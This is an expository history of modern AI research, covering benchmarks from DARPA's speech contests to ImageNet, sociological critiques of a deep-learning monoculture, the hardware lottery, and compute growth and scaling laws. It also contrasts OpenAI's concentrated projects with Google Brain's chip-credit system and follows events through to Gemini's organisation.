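For ImageNet's top-5 error, ℓ is 1 when all five guesses are wrong and 0 otherwise. The result is a good estimate of how the model would do on new data of the same kind if the test examples were not used to build the model, are a random sample of that kind of data, and are numerous enough. With ImageNet's 150,000 test images, chance in the choice of images would typically shift an error rate of 16% by about a tenth of a percentage point, so it cannot explain a lead of ten points.

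Whoever publishes a benchmark's data and scoring rule defines the problem for everyone who uses it. All the teams train on the same examples, so a difference in scores comes from the method, or from the effort and computing power behind it. The organisers hold back the test answers, so sceptics don't have to take a team's word for its result. With a single score, people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree about who did better. The ranking is public, so everyone can see which method is ahead, and many contests require the winner to explain how it works.

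For a doctoral student who wants a paper accepted next year, the obvious course is to improve the leading method slightly. When hundreds of students reason this way, the whole field moves without anyone directing it. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI by two sociologists, a top benchmark score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences, although it was never enough by itself.

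Practice was looser than this description. According to the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, where anyone could tune a model against them. ImageNet's contest was stricter than most. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how rankings also reinforce themselves. A method that becomes fashionable attracts more people to tune it, which raises its scores further and makes it look better than neglected rivals. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge work by its ideas, cites evidence that changing the random starting point of training can produce differences larger than the improvements researchers report. A student who follows the ranking may therefore choose a method that scored higher by chance.

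### From DARPA's speech contests to ImageNet

DARPA, the US defence research agency, made this way of working the norm in AI, but it had first tried something close to the opposite. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its first computing programmes from 1962 to 1964, wanted to "fund people, not projects". For about three decades the agency gave large grants with few conditions to a small group of researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Koch and Peterson report that programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders in the room reacted.

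The researchers in this circle had as much freedom as anyone later had at Google Brain, but their results disappointed their funders. Rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and had no way to settle the question. They demonstrated their programs on small puzzles, but success there seldom carried over to larger problems. When commercial systems built on hand-written rules also failed to meet expectations in the late 1980s, funding largely disappeared. This history counts against the view that freedom produced the later breakthroughs, but it doesn't refute it, because the computers of the time were too slow to test most of the ideas, and researchers with less freedom would have had the same computers.

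DARPA had experimented with firm targets in one area, speech. According to Alspector and Dietterich (2020) in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, a programme that began in 1971 gave its teams five years to build a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers, handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand less than 10% of what was said. The agency left the method open. At Carnegie Mellon, a large team built one system, while James Baker and Raj Reddy built another around a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states and learns from recordings how likely each step is.

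In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. According to a talk abstract published by AAAS (2011), the American scientific society, the contest was originally meant to protect against fraud.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries, a system of hand-written rules from Reddy's group and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The scoring was crude, since it counted correct words and ignored which words mattered to the meaning, but the results settled a dispute that years of debate had not.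 Some researchers disliked the contests, and one complained that they were "like being in first grade again", but few could afford to refuse the money.

These contests were bottom-up only in that the teams chose their methods, while DARPA chose the problem. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written several histories of the programme, thinks the social side has received too little credit. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), he argues that the common tasks, with their frequent meetings to discuss progress, built research communities that spanned institutions and countries.

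The practice soon spread beyond the agency. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the graduate student David Aha set up an online repository that made many datasets easy to obtain. Researchers at Bell Labs introduced MNIST in 1993. Conferences began to run contests without government involvement, and companies such as Netflix paid for some of them. ImageNet's annual competition, from 2010 to 2017, had all the elements of the DARPA design except the grant for the winner.

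By 2012, researchers were setting many of the tests that steered other researchers. Koch and Peterson argue that AI advanced because it gave up its autonomy to outsiders, who chose the tasks. Outsiders did choose the tasks in the speech contests, but Li was a researcher in the field when she began ImageNet, and Aha was a student.

### The charge that benchmarks narrowed the field

The sociologists Koch and Peterson base their history on archives, published recollections, 45 interviews (some with the officials who introduced the contests) and data on 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords associated with five approaches to machine learning, then used a statistical model to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed.

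Until about 2012 several approaches coexisted. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, which people can inspect to see how they work, were popular first. Support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible margin and have attractive mathematical guarantees, took over in the mid-1990s, and newer Bayesian methods competed with them in the 2000s. All of these methods scored about equally well on the small datasets and slow computers of the time. Reviewers also cared about things other than accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, and this practice favoured methods that could learn from little data.

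From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while the publication rate for other approaches stayed roughly flat, so the other approaches' share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop, increasing its yield but losing variety.

Koch and Peterson explain the change by how well neural networks suited benchmarks. The Toronto network of 2012 resembled one that LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable weights where his had about 10,000. They argue that other methods could not make the same use of GPUs and very large datasets, so only neural networks kept rising in the rankings as researchers added more of both. Tables of accuracy then displaced the learning curves. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, describes a symbiosis in which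 benchmarks rewarded what large networks did best, and reviewers relied mostly on scores because the networks were so hard to interpret. Koch and Peterson list electricity use, invasions of privacy to collect data, and models that nobody can explain as drawbacks.

They write that AI made its fastest progress after, and largely because, the field gave up its autonomy. They see this as a challenge to the belief that science needs undirected exploration.

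The counts are good evidence of when and how sharply the field changed, but weaker evidence of why. A keyword count can't show whether a researcher dropped Bayesian methods to protect a career or after deciding that neural networks worked better. If neural networks did work better on most problems, even a healthy field would have produced fewer papers on the alternatives. The two sociologists consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture builds knowledge better or worse than basic science does.

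Benchmarks alone cannot have caused the narrowing, because the field had used them for 25 years without it. The field narrowed when one method could make use of nearly unlimited data and computing power. Even then, researchers used that one family of methods in many different ways. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that researchers explored new network designs between 2012 and 2017, and attention and the Transformer both date from those years.

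### The reply that benchmarks let outsiders win

Defenders of benchmarks point out that neural networks, once marginal, gained acceptance through the same tests. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, a 2023 collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning carried a stigma, and that only striking results on a test the community understood changed people's minds. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, acceptance might have come many years later or not at all.

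The history partly supports this reply. Established experts in computer vision would probably have kept neural networks out for longer if left to their own judgment. The ImageNet contest scored an entry from two students and their supervisor, who had no standing in the vision community, by the same rule as every other entry. Hidden Markov models had won out over the linguists' approach in much the same way 25 years earlier. The AAAS abstract suggests that the lower barrier to entry may be among the most important effects of the system.

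But outsiders can win only if there is a test that shows their method's strengths. Schmidhuber's wins on small image datasets in 2011 changed few minds, and neural networks had no such test until someone built a large dataset. Researchers who want a model that explains its outputs, or that learns from a handful of examples, have had no equivalent opportunity, because the prominent contests scored accuracy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, discusses Koch and Peterson's argument that the standard tests suit methods whose scores rise reliably with scale.

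The criticism and the response to it apply to different periods. In 2012 a minority of researchers used the benchmark ranking to overturn a consensus. A few years later their method had become the consensus, and extending it was the safest way to get published.

### What happened to researchers who kept to their subjects

If the rewards of publication steered people, those who kept to their earlier research should have fared worse. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) tested this in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*. They followed 5,359 scientists who had published at least once between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences, and tracked their papers at both until 2022. On average, these scientists had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off.

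In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, alongside the older ICML and NeurIPS. Bao and colleagues extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and compared how often each topic appeared at ICLR and at the two older conferences in the same year. The gap shrank over the next decade as the 50 topics that had most distinguished ICLR became steadily more common at ICML and NeurIPS, either because reviewers came to prefer them or because people submitted more papers on them.

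To measure persistence, the team used a language model trained on scientific papers to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar papers getting similar lists. They then compared each scientist's new papers in a given year with that person's earlier ones. Because sets of texts tend to look different when their sizes differ, the team drew equal-sized samples 1,000 times and averaged the results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the average was 41. Someone who began to apply neural networks to a familiar problem would score lower, because the method had changed.

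They scored each paper's impact from 0 to 100 by ranking its citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year. Their main calculation compares each scientist's results in different years. It adjusts for the calendar year, the scientist's results in the previous year, the number and standing of co-authors, and how often they had worked together.

Before 2013, persistence had no measurable relation to citations. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence was associated with a fall of 1.77 percentile points in citation impact. It was also associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, though about 0.23 of that advantage had existed before the shift. The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew to about 2.8 percentile points by 2022.

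Scientists with more to lose from changing direction tended to change less. Each extra paper in one year was associated with three to four more points of persistence in the next. Larger and longer-standing teams also adapted more slowly. Bao and colleagues say that previously successful scientists were slower to move, but this was mainly related to how much they had published. A rise of 50 percentile points in earlier citation impact predicted less than one extra point of persistence. Few scientists broke completely with their earlier work. In about 60% of cases after 2012, a scientist's yearly persistence score fell between 25 and 50.

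These are correlations, and the effect is modest. A typical paper would drop from the middle of the ranking to just below it, and the full calculation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in impact. Scientists chose whether to change, and those who moved furthest may have had skills that transferred especially well. Part of the penalty reflects fashion, since it shrank by about a fifth when the team compared papers only with others on the same topic in the same year. The team also matched 926 persistent scientists with 926 similar ones who had moved more. The persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year, and its impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

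The number of scientists who had a paper at either conference that the team could compare with their earlier work also fell, from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left tended to be less productive and less cited, and the penalty grew slightly when the team added them back under neutral assumptions. Citations at selective conferences cannot separate a paper's quality from its subject's popularity. Bao and colleagues also warn that deep learning spread unusually fast, with heavy support from industry, so the pattern may differ in other fields.

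The result is also weak evidence about stubbornness, because the score measures how far scientists moved from their own earlier work, in any direction. Those whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013 and, if anything, changed less. Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks through decades of neglect, and few people in the field gained more from the shift to deep learning.

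The study therefore suggests that the steering was gentle. A scientist could ignore deep learning for years and keep publishing, with only a small loss in citations. Compulsion would have had a much larger effect. The rewards changed gradually, most people adjusted partway, and the focus of the conferences as a whole shifted.

### How cheap parallel chips selected the method

Researchers can test a method on a benchmark only if they have the machines to run it. Hooker (2020), then at Google Brain, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

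Neural networks are her main example of a good idea that repeatedly lost out. Most of the parts existed early. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with later reinventions, and LeCun had trained a convolutional network with it by 1989. But neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying large matrices. GPUs suit this work better than ordinary processors, which pass all their data through a single narrow channel to memory. Google's 2012 cat-detecting network used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

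Engineers tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the projects were short-lived because each new version cost too much and no mass market existed to pay for it. Video game players eventually provided that market. The available software also suited the rival school of AI, which worked with rules and symbols, better than it suited neural networks. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages designed for logic and rules, and researchers who wanted to build a neural network mostly had to write it in lower-level code.

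Hooker thinks the available hardware still influences which research ideas succeed. For example, in 2017 Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks, which were designed to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built for the operations that standard networks use. Developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design chips for methods that customers already use.

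This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe which ideas would have won on different chips, and Hooker admits that modelling this is difficult. Neural networks are a convincing example because they succeeded once suitable hardware arrived, but capsule networks may simply be a weaker design. Researchers can also shape hardware, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) emphasises. GPUs happened to suit deep learning, whose success then led Google to build the TPU.

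Growth in computing power can be measured more directly. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train 123 milestone systems published since 1952. The yearly growth rates in the table are calculated from the doubling times they found.

| Period and type of system | Systems | Doubling time (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months (17–29) | about 1.5 times |
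| 2010–2022, ordinary scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4–9) | about 4.3 times |
| September 2015–2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months (8–17) | about 2.3 times |

Between 2012 and 2018, training compute would have risen about tenfold at the older rate and about 6,000-fold at the newer one. The older rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The newer rate is much too fast for better chips to explain, so researchers must also have used more chips, run them for longer and spent more. Cheap GPUs made the first experiments possible, and the later growth came largely from decisions to pay for bigger ones.

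The large-scale group began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Large companies trained its systems, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems of the same date. Sevilla and colleagues picked the group's members by intuition and justified the choice statistically afterwards. They caution that its slower doubling time may be noise in a small sample. An earlier OpenAI estimate, based on 15 systems, put the doubling time at 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Sevilla and colleagues think this figure is too short because OpenAI fitted one trend to ordinary and very large systems together.

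They are more confident about the acceleration around 2010, although it has no sharp starting point. The results barely change if the new era begins in 2012 instead. So 2012, the year of the Toronto network, stands out much more for the change in opinion than for any change in computing power.

### What this view explains

Benchmarks, data and faster chips explain the timing well. The main idea for training deep networks had been widely known since 1986. According to Koch and Peterson, Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that GPUs could greatly speed up neural network training. ImageNet's contest began in 2010, and the decisive result came within two years. Several groups, including Schmidhuber's laboratory and the corporate speech teams, also reached similar results independently. That pattern suggests that conditions across the field had made the advance possible, and it is hard to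 attribute to the culture of any one laboratory.

The same conditions explain the field's direction. Once researchers judged models by accuracy and more computing power reliably raised it, they converged on larger neural networks without a common employer or plan. Free inquiry alone gives no reason to expect this, since researchers following their curiosity might as easily have pursued many different approaches.

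Shared conditions cannot explain why particular people acted on them first. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the deep learning revolution to larger datasets, GPUs, and algorithms that could train complex networks. Any competent group could get the first two. Every team in the 2012 contest had the same training images, and the Toronto team used consumer graphics cards. The closest competitors still entered systems built on hand-designed features.

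In the first two years of the ImageNet contest, the best entries relied on hand-designed features, so the rankings encouraged students to make small improvements to those systems. Sutskever and Krizhevsky bet on a neural network instead, although the leading entries gave them no reason to expect it to win. After their win in October 2012, the benchmark and faster chips led the rest of the field to neural networks too.

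## The view that further progress needed concentrated projects

By 2017 most machine learning researchers had moved to neural networks, and any well-funded lab could download the same datasets and buy much the same chips. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later helped run Google Brain, argues that small teams were by then no longer the best way to make progress. He thinks OpenAI overtook Google, a much larger rival, because it concentrated its people and chips on a few goals while Google kept letting researchers choose their own.

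### Luan's case against the small team

When Luan joined OpenAI, it had little technical identity. He told Latent Space that it was the place to work if you lived in San Francisco and didn't want to commute to Google in Mountain View or move to London, where DeepMind was. On his second or third day, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked him to manage their direct reports so that they could go back to technical work.

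Luan compares the leader of a lab that pursues a few large outcomes, whether or not the methods are new, to someone who allocates a portfolio of investments. The leader persuades very able people to work on a small number of good ideas, moves resources towards the ideas that begin to work, and starts to break up the efforts that don't. A leader who promotes too many ideas never has enough people and chips for any of them. Luan says Google was not in the habit of concentrating resources this way when he worked there.

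Concentration of this kind is worthwhile only if a large experiment can show something that 20 small ones cannot, and in 2017 nobody could demonstrate that for language. Sutskever kept telling colleagues that the world would be covered in data centres, but Luan admits that they had the conviction before they had the results. The year he gives for the change is therefore when a few people committed to the idea without proof.

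### The Dota project

OpenAI's first very large project was a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain why they thought the game was harder than chess or Go. The program makes some 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Each team sees only part of the map, and the program typically has 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from at any moment.

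The program, OpenAI Five, used one network of about 159 million weights, with a separate copy for each of the five players. It learned by reinforcement learning, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It received rewards for winning and for smaller things such as collecting resources. The team chose these rewards at the start, using its knowledge of the game.

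The paper, which has 25 authors, describes a single training run that lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. OpenAI rented the machines from Google's cloud service, and up to 1,536 GPUs updated the weights at once. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

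A training run this long created a problem that small projects rarely have. The team kept improving its code, and the game's owner kept releasing new versions with different rules, including one eight days before the most important match. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the team developed a method it called surgery, which transferred the trained weights into a changed network without losing skill. It used surgery more than twenty times in ten months.

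On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This win rate slightly overstates its strength, because 3,140 of its 7,215 wins came in games that the human side abandoned, some of them probably for technical reasons. The program also played a simplified version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters and hand-written rules for what they bought.

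Berner and colleagues write that the key ingredient was scaling up existing methods, which supports Luan's point about novelty. They also admit that each experiment was so large and expensive that they could not investigate every part of the system, and that they settled many details, some of them important, by habit or early tests. The project therefore showed much more about what the method could do than about why it worked.

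Luan has since criticized the method, telling Latent Space that reinforcement learning from scratch is a terrible way to reach general intelligence quickly, because the program has to rediscover what people already know. A model trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge. So the Dota project, OpenAI's largest bet of 2018, did not lead directly to its later success, but it left the company with a system for very large training runs and people who knew how to use it. Four of the Dota paper's 25 authors were also among the GPT-3 paper's 31.

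### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's language models began on a smaller scale. Alec Radford, a researcher there, was deeply interested in applying Transformers to text. After GPT-1, he worked on a larger version, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The GPT-2 paper had six authors, including Radford, Luan and Sutskever. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages.

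Luan remembers rushing to help Radford finish the paper. The model description was, as far as he recalls, one paragraph long, because the model was a standard Transformer. They both expected the field's older figures to hate the paper for its lack of novelty. Its contribution was the data and the scale. Luan calls it one of the first papers in which OpenAI cared only about solving the problem, not about whether the solution used clever new ideas.

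GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money for what followed. Luan flew to Seattle with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its finance chief for a last meeting with Microsoft. He presented OpenAI's research plan and demonstrated a slightly larger GPT-2 that the team had finished a day or two earlier. Then he had to let Microsoft's leaders type in whatever they liked, which he had lain awake worrying about the night before. Microsoft invested $1 billion. An investor can try out one striking model in a meeting, which is hard to do with a hundred papers on different subjects.

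GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

| Project | Date | Weights | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | tens | 6 |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | 159 million | about 770 | 25 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | about 3,640 | 31 |

In early 2019, OpenAI's heavily staffed project was Dota, but a team a quarter of its size, with perhaps a tenth of its compute or less, was producing the work that turned out to matter more. OpenAI's advantage was that it could notice this and move its resources within about a year. That fits Luan's picture of the leader as a portfolio allocator better than his talk of giant bets.

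Luan says he woke up stressed every day while GPT-3 was in training. Google had invented the Transformer and had far more chips. It also employed Noam Shazeer, who had talked about models with a trillion weights as early as 2017. Luan assumed Shazeer was doing the same research and would finish first.

### Why scaling laws made concentration rational

Until 2020 the argument for very large models rested mostly on instinct and a few good results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave it a formula. The group, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained many Transformers of different sizes on web text and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the −log p cost again, averaged over the text, with p now the probability of the correct next token, a word or piece of a word. When each model had the best size for its compute budget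 C, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. With ten times the compute, its loss would be about 2.67 and that probability about 7%. A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million.

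These are poor returns by most standards, but they were predictable. A laboratory could train small models and extrapolate from the results to estimate what a far more expensive model would achieve before paying for it. Most research ideas cannot be forecast this way. An executive choosing between a hundred speculative projects and one large model now had an estimate of what the large model would achieve.

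The small exponent also made it unattractive to divide compute among many projects. If a lab split its compute equally among 100 researchers, each could train a model with a loss about 26% higher than that of a single model trained with all of it. The GPT-3 paper, published four months later, extended the line by about two more powers of ten of compute and found at most a slight departure from it.

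The formula predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but nobody could have used it to predict that GPT-3 would pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the ability that made it famous. It also assumes a fixed method. A better method shifts the whole line, so a lab that is happy with its method can use the formula to justify a large run, but not to decide how much to spend on looking for a better method.

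### The 2022 correction, and scaling since then

Part of the method turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most extra compute should go into a larger model, with the number of weights growing roughly as the 0.7 power of compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a project with ten times the compute would train a model five times larger on only twice as much text.

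Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many weights and train on about 3.2 times as much text. The researchers pointed out that in the earlier experiments, the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps had not matched the length of each run.

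DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights and used about the same compute, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute used for GPT-3 could have trained a model of about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

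The best-known concentrated project of the period used its compute inefficiently, and other developers copied its allocation for about two years. DeepMind, a separate lab with its own approach to language models, found the mistake. This is an argument against putting everything into one effort, but DeepMind was not a loose collection of independent researchers, and finding the mistake took hundreds of training runs.

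Developers no longer plan mainly by either formula. Both describe how to train a model to a given loss with the least compute, and ignore the compute needed to run it afterwards. In its 2023 LLaMA paper, Meta argued that a smaller model trained on far more text than Hoffmann's rule suggests is often the better choice, because it uses less compute on each of millions of requests. The smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, was trained on a trillion tokens, or about 140 per weight.

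Developers also train large models partly to make small ones from them. Dean explained the method, called distillation, to Latent Space in February 2026. The small model learns more from the large model's full set of probabilities than it would from the correct answers alone. Google has used this to make its cheaper Flash models at least as good as the previous generation's larger Pro models. Dean and two colleagues developed the technique in 2014, originally to combine about 50 specialised image models into one that was practical for Google to run.

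A larger change is that predicting text is now only one stage of training. In a 2025 interview, Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan*, Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, says that he and some colleagues already doubted in 2020 that prediction would be enough. Such training penalises a model for discovering anything new, since new knowledge is absent from the training text. Reinforcement learning can find new things, as AlphaGo had shown, and labs now combine the two. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, similarly expected diminishing returns from pre-training and thought that reasoning would define 2025.

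None of this has made research cheap. Luan says a modern lab's job is to build "a factory that reliably turns out models", and much of the difficulty is engineering, such as keeping a huge cluster running when individual machines fail. Labs now use extra compute for several stages of training and for letting a model work longer on each question, so they can't use a single curve to predict how much the next tenfold increase will improve their models.

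### Chip credits at Google Brain

Google had chips, money and the inventors of the Transformer, but Luan says it did not build GPT-3 because of how it was organised. Brain gave each researcher one credit to spend on chip time in an internal market. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, also former Google researchers, describe the system in The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The price of a chip rose and fell with demand, and people could pool their credits.

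If 20 researchers have one credit each, and one of them wants to train a language model that needs all 20 credits for a month, she must persuade 19 colleagues to lend her theirs and stop their own projects for that month. If each colleague is independently 90% likely to agree, the chance that all 19 do is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. Even 20 credits won't be enough if demand pushes up the price of chips during the month. A manager who controlled the chips could approve the job in an afternoon.

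If a researcher asks her colleagues to pool their compute for one large model, they have sensible reasons to refuse. Each would give up work that might lead to a paper in exchange for a place in the middle of a long author list. By Kaplan's formula, 20 times the compute would lower the model's loss by about 14% compared with what she could do alone. The formula was published in 2020, so she could not have given them this estimate earlier.

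Luan gives a similar description. He says anyone who wanted to run a giant job first had to talk 19 or 20 colleagues out of running theirs. He spent a year leading Google's work on large language models, and says the people there fought valiantly but could not get enough support. He thinks that if Google had recognised that Shazeer knew how to scale models and given him half of its TPUs, as it should have, "they would have destroyed us".

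Shazeer has a favorable view of the credits, although they have been blamed for holding him back. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he compared them to a universal basic income paid in chips. When managers hand out chips from above, he says, every team has a reason to report that its idea is working and deserves more of them. A researcher with a fixed credit gains nothing by defending a failed idea and can drop it to try another. He thinks Brain was quite good at this.

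The two men are describing different errors. Equal shares may never give a good idea the chips it needs, while central allocation may leave chips with a bad idea for too long because nobody close to it will admit that it has failed. In the example of the 20 researchers, colleagues' refusals might stop either a GPT-3 or an expensive failure. How often each error happens matters more than which sounds worse, and nobody has published a count.

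Pooling credits worked well on a small scale. Goldie remembers colleagues running jobs on teammates' credits while those teammates slept or were on holiday, and calls it a powerful way to "bond together and make something happen".

Google's published work also shows that it was more able to start large projects than Luan's account suggests. In October 2019 Google researchers, including Shazeer, released T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, about seven times as many as GPT-2. In January 2021 Shazeer and two colleagues described a model with up to 1.6 trillion weights. It used only a small part of its weights for each token, so it needed far less compute than a conventional model of that size, but it was a trillion-weight model of the kind he had been talking about. However, Google did not put as much compute as GPT-3 used into one conventional model at the same time as OpenAI. Its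 PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, came in April 2022, almost two years after GPT-3.

### Dean's memo and the origin of Gemini

In the February 2026 interview, Latent Space's hosts asked Dean about Luan's account that OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one project, while Google gave everybody a quota. Dean replied that he "would somewhat agree". He described a one-page internal memo in which he said Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources".

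Dean was mostly concerned about division between teams, whereas Luan's complaint was about individuals. Brain and the wider Google Research had their own large language models, other groups there were building models that handled images as well as text, and DeepMind had Chinchilla for language and Flamingo for images and text. Google was splitting its compute and its best people among these efforts. Dean proposed that one team train a single model that could handle every kind of input from the start. Chinchilla and Flamingo both date from spring 2022, so the situation he described probably lasted at least two years after GPT-3.

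If Dean's diagnosis is right, the credits were only part of the problem. The company had several large language models in progress, so people had evidently found a way to pool chips, but no one had the authority to tell the teams to stop competing with one another. Abolishing the credits would not have fixed that, because DeepMind was a separate organisation and directed its research from the top.

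The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the question urgent, and in April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind. Dean proposed the name Gemini, Latin for twins, for the joint model because two organisations were coming together. He also liked the reference to NASA's Gemini programme, which prepared the way for the Apollo moon landings. Dean says the project began with his one-page memo. That may well be true, but Google was also under heavy pressure from OpenAI, and the memo alone is unlikely to have brought about a merger of two large laboratories.

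Shazeer, who later became one of Gemini's leaders, called its organisation "mostly top-down". He thought this had been very good in some ways, because people collaborated more and five groups were less likely to build the same thing. But as a leader he heard from hundreds of groups, and nearly all of them said their work was going well and they needed more chips. He wanted some bottom-up allocation as well, so that people had reason both to cooperate and to abandon failing work.

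### What researchers gave up

Some drawbacks have become clearer since the merger. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai told The Star that it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024 one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips now tend to pick short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini, because leaders find those easier to support.

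Dai's own idea began in 2025, when he photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He concluded that he would never get enough compute inside Google to work on the problem, and left to found a company to work on it. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, says that some researchers at the top labs work on language models although their real interests lie elsewhere. Researchers who join the main training run get compute and promotions, while others may get no chips.

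Ioannis Antonoglou's case bears more directly on whether concentration works. He worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, where he says he had plenty of compute, and then on Gemini. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier, but in 2024 they were not sure Google would pursue it, so they left to start a company. Reinforcement learning on top of a language model then became central to the whole field. A lab that concentrates its resources does well when its leaders choose correctly, and in this case two of Google's researchers seem to have recognized the next step before Google did.

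Google told the reporters that it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities, including long-term research. This is difficult because its cloud customers want the same chips. The critics in the story are mostly founders who have raised money by promising to do what Google would not, but their complaints agree in detail with what Shazeer, then one of the project's leaders, had said about its incentives.

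### Interested witnesses and a comparison of two

Almost everyone who has described this contest had something to gain from their account. Luan gave his fullest account while running Adept, a start-up that built software agents. He divided the history of AI into phases and said that third-phase companies like his would beat second-phase ones, as OpenAI had beaten Google. Dean, then Google's chief scientist, was describing his own memo, which he believed had worked.

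Shazeer's praise for the old bottom-up system carries more weight because he was helping to run its replacement at the time. Moyo (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* that Shazeer, whom Luan thought Google should have backed, left Google in June 2026 for OpenAI, Luan's former employer. Altman said Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began.

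Dean also left, and according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, he is a co-founder of Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He said that working outside a public company gave the team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. The same reorganisation in August 2026 put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind's daily operations and of Gemini. The next flagship model was then months behind schedule, so a single, centrally directed project can also be late.

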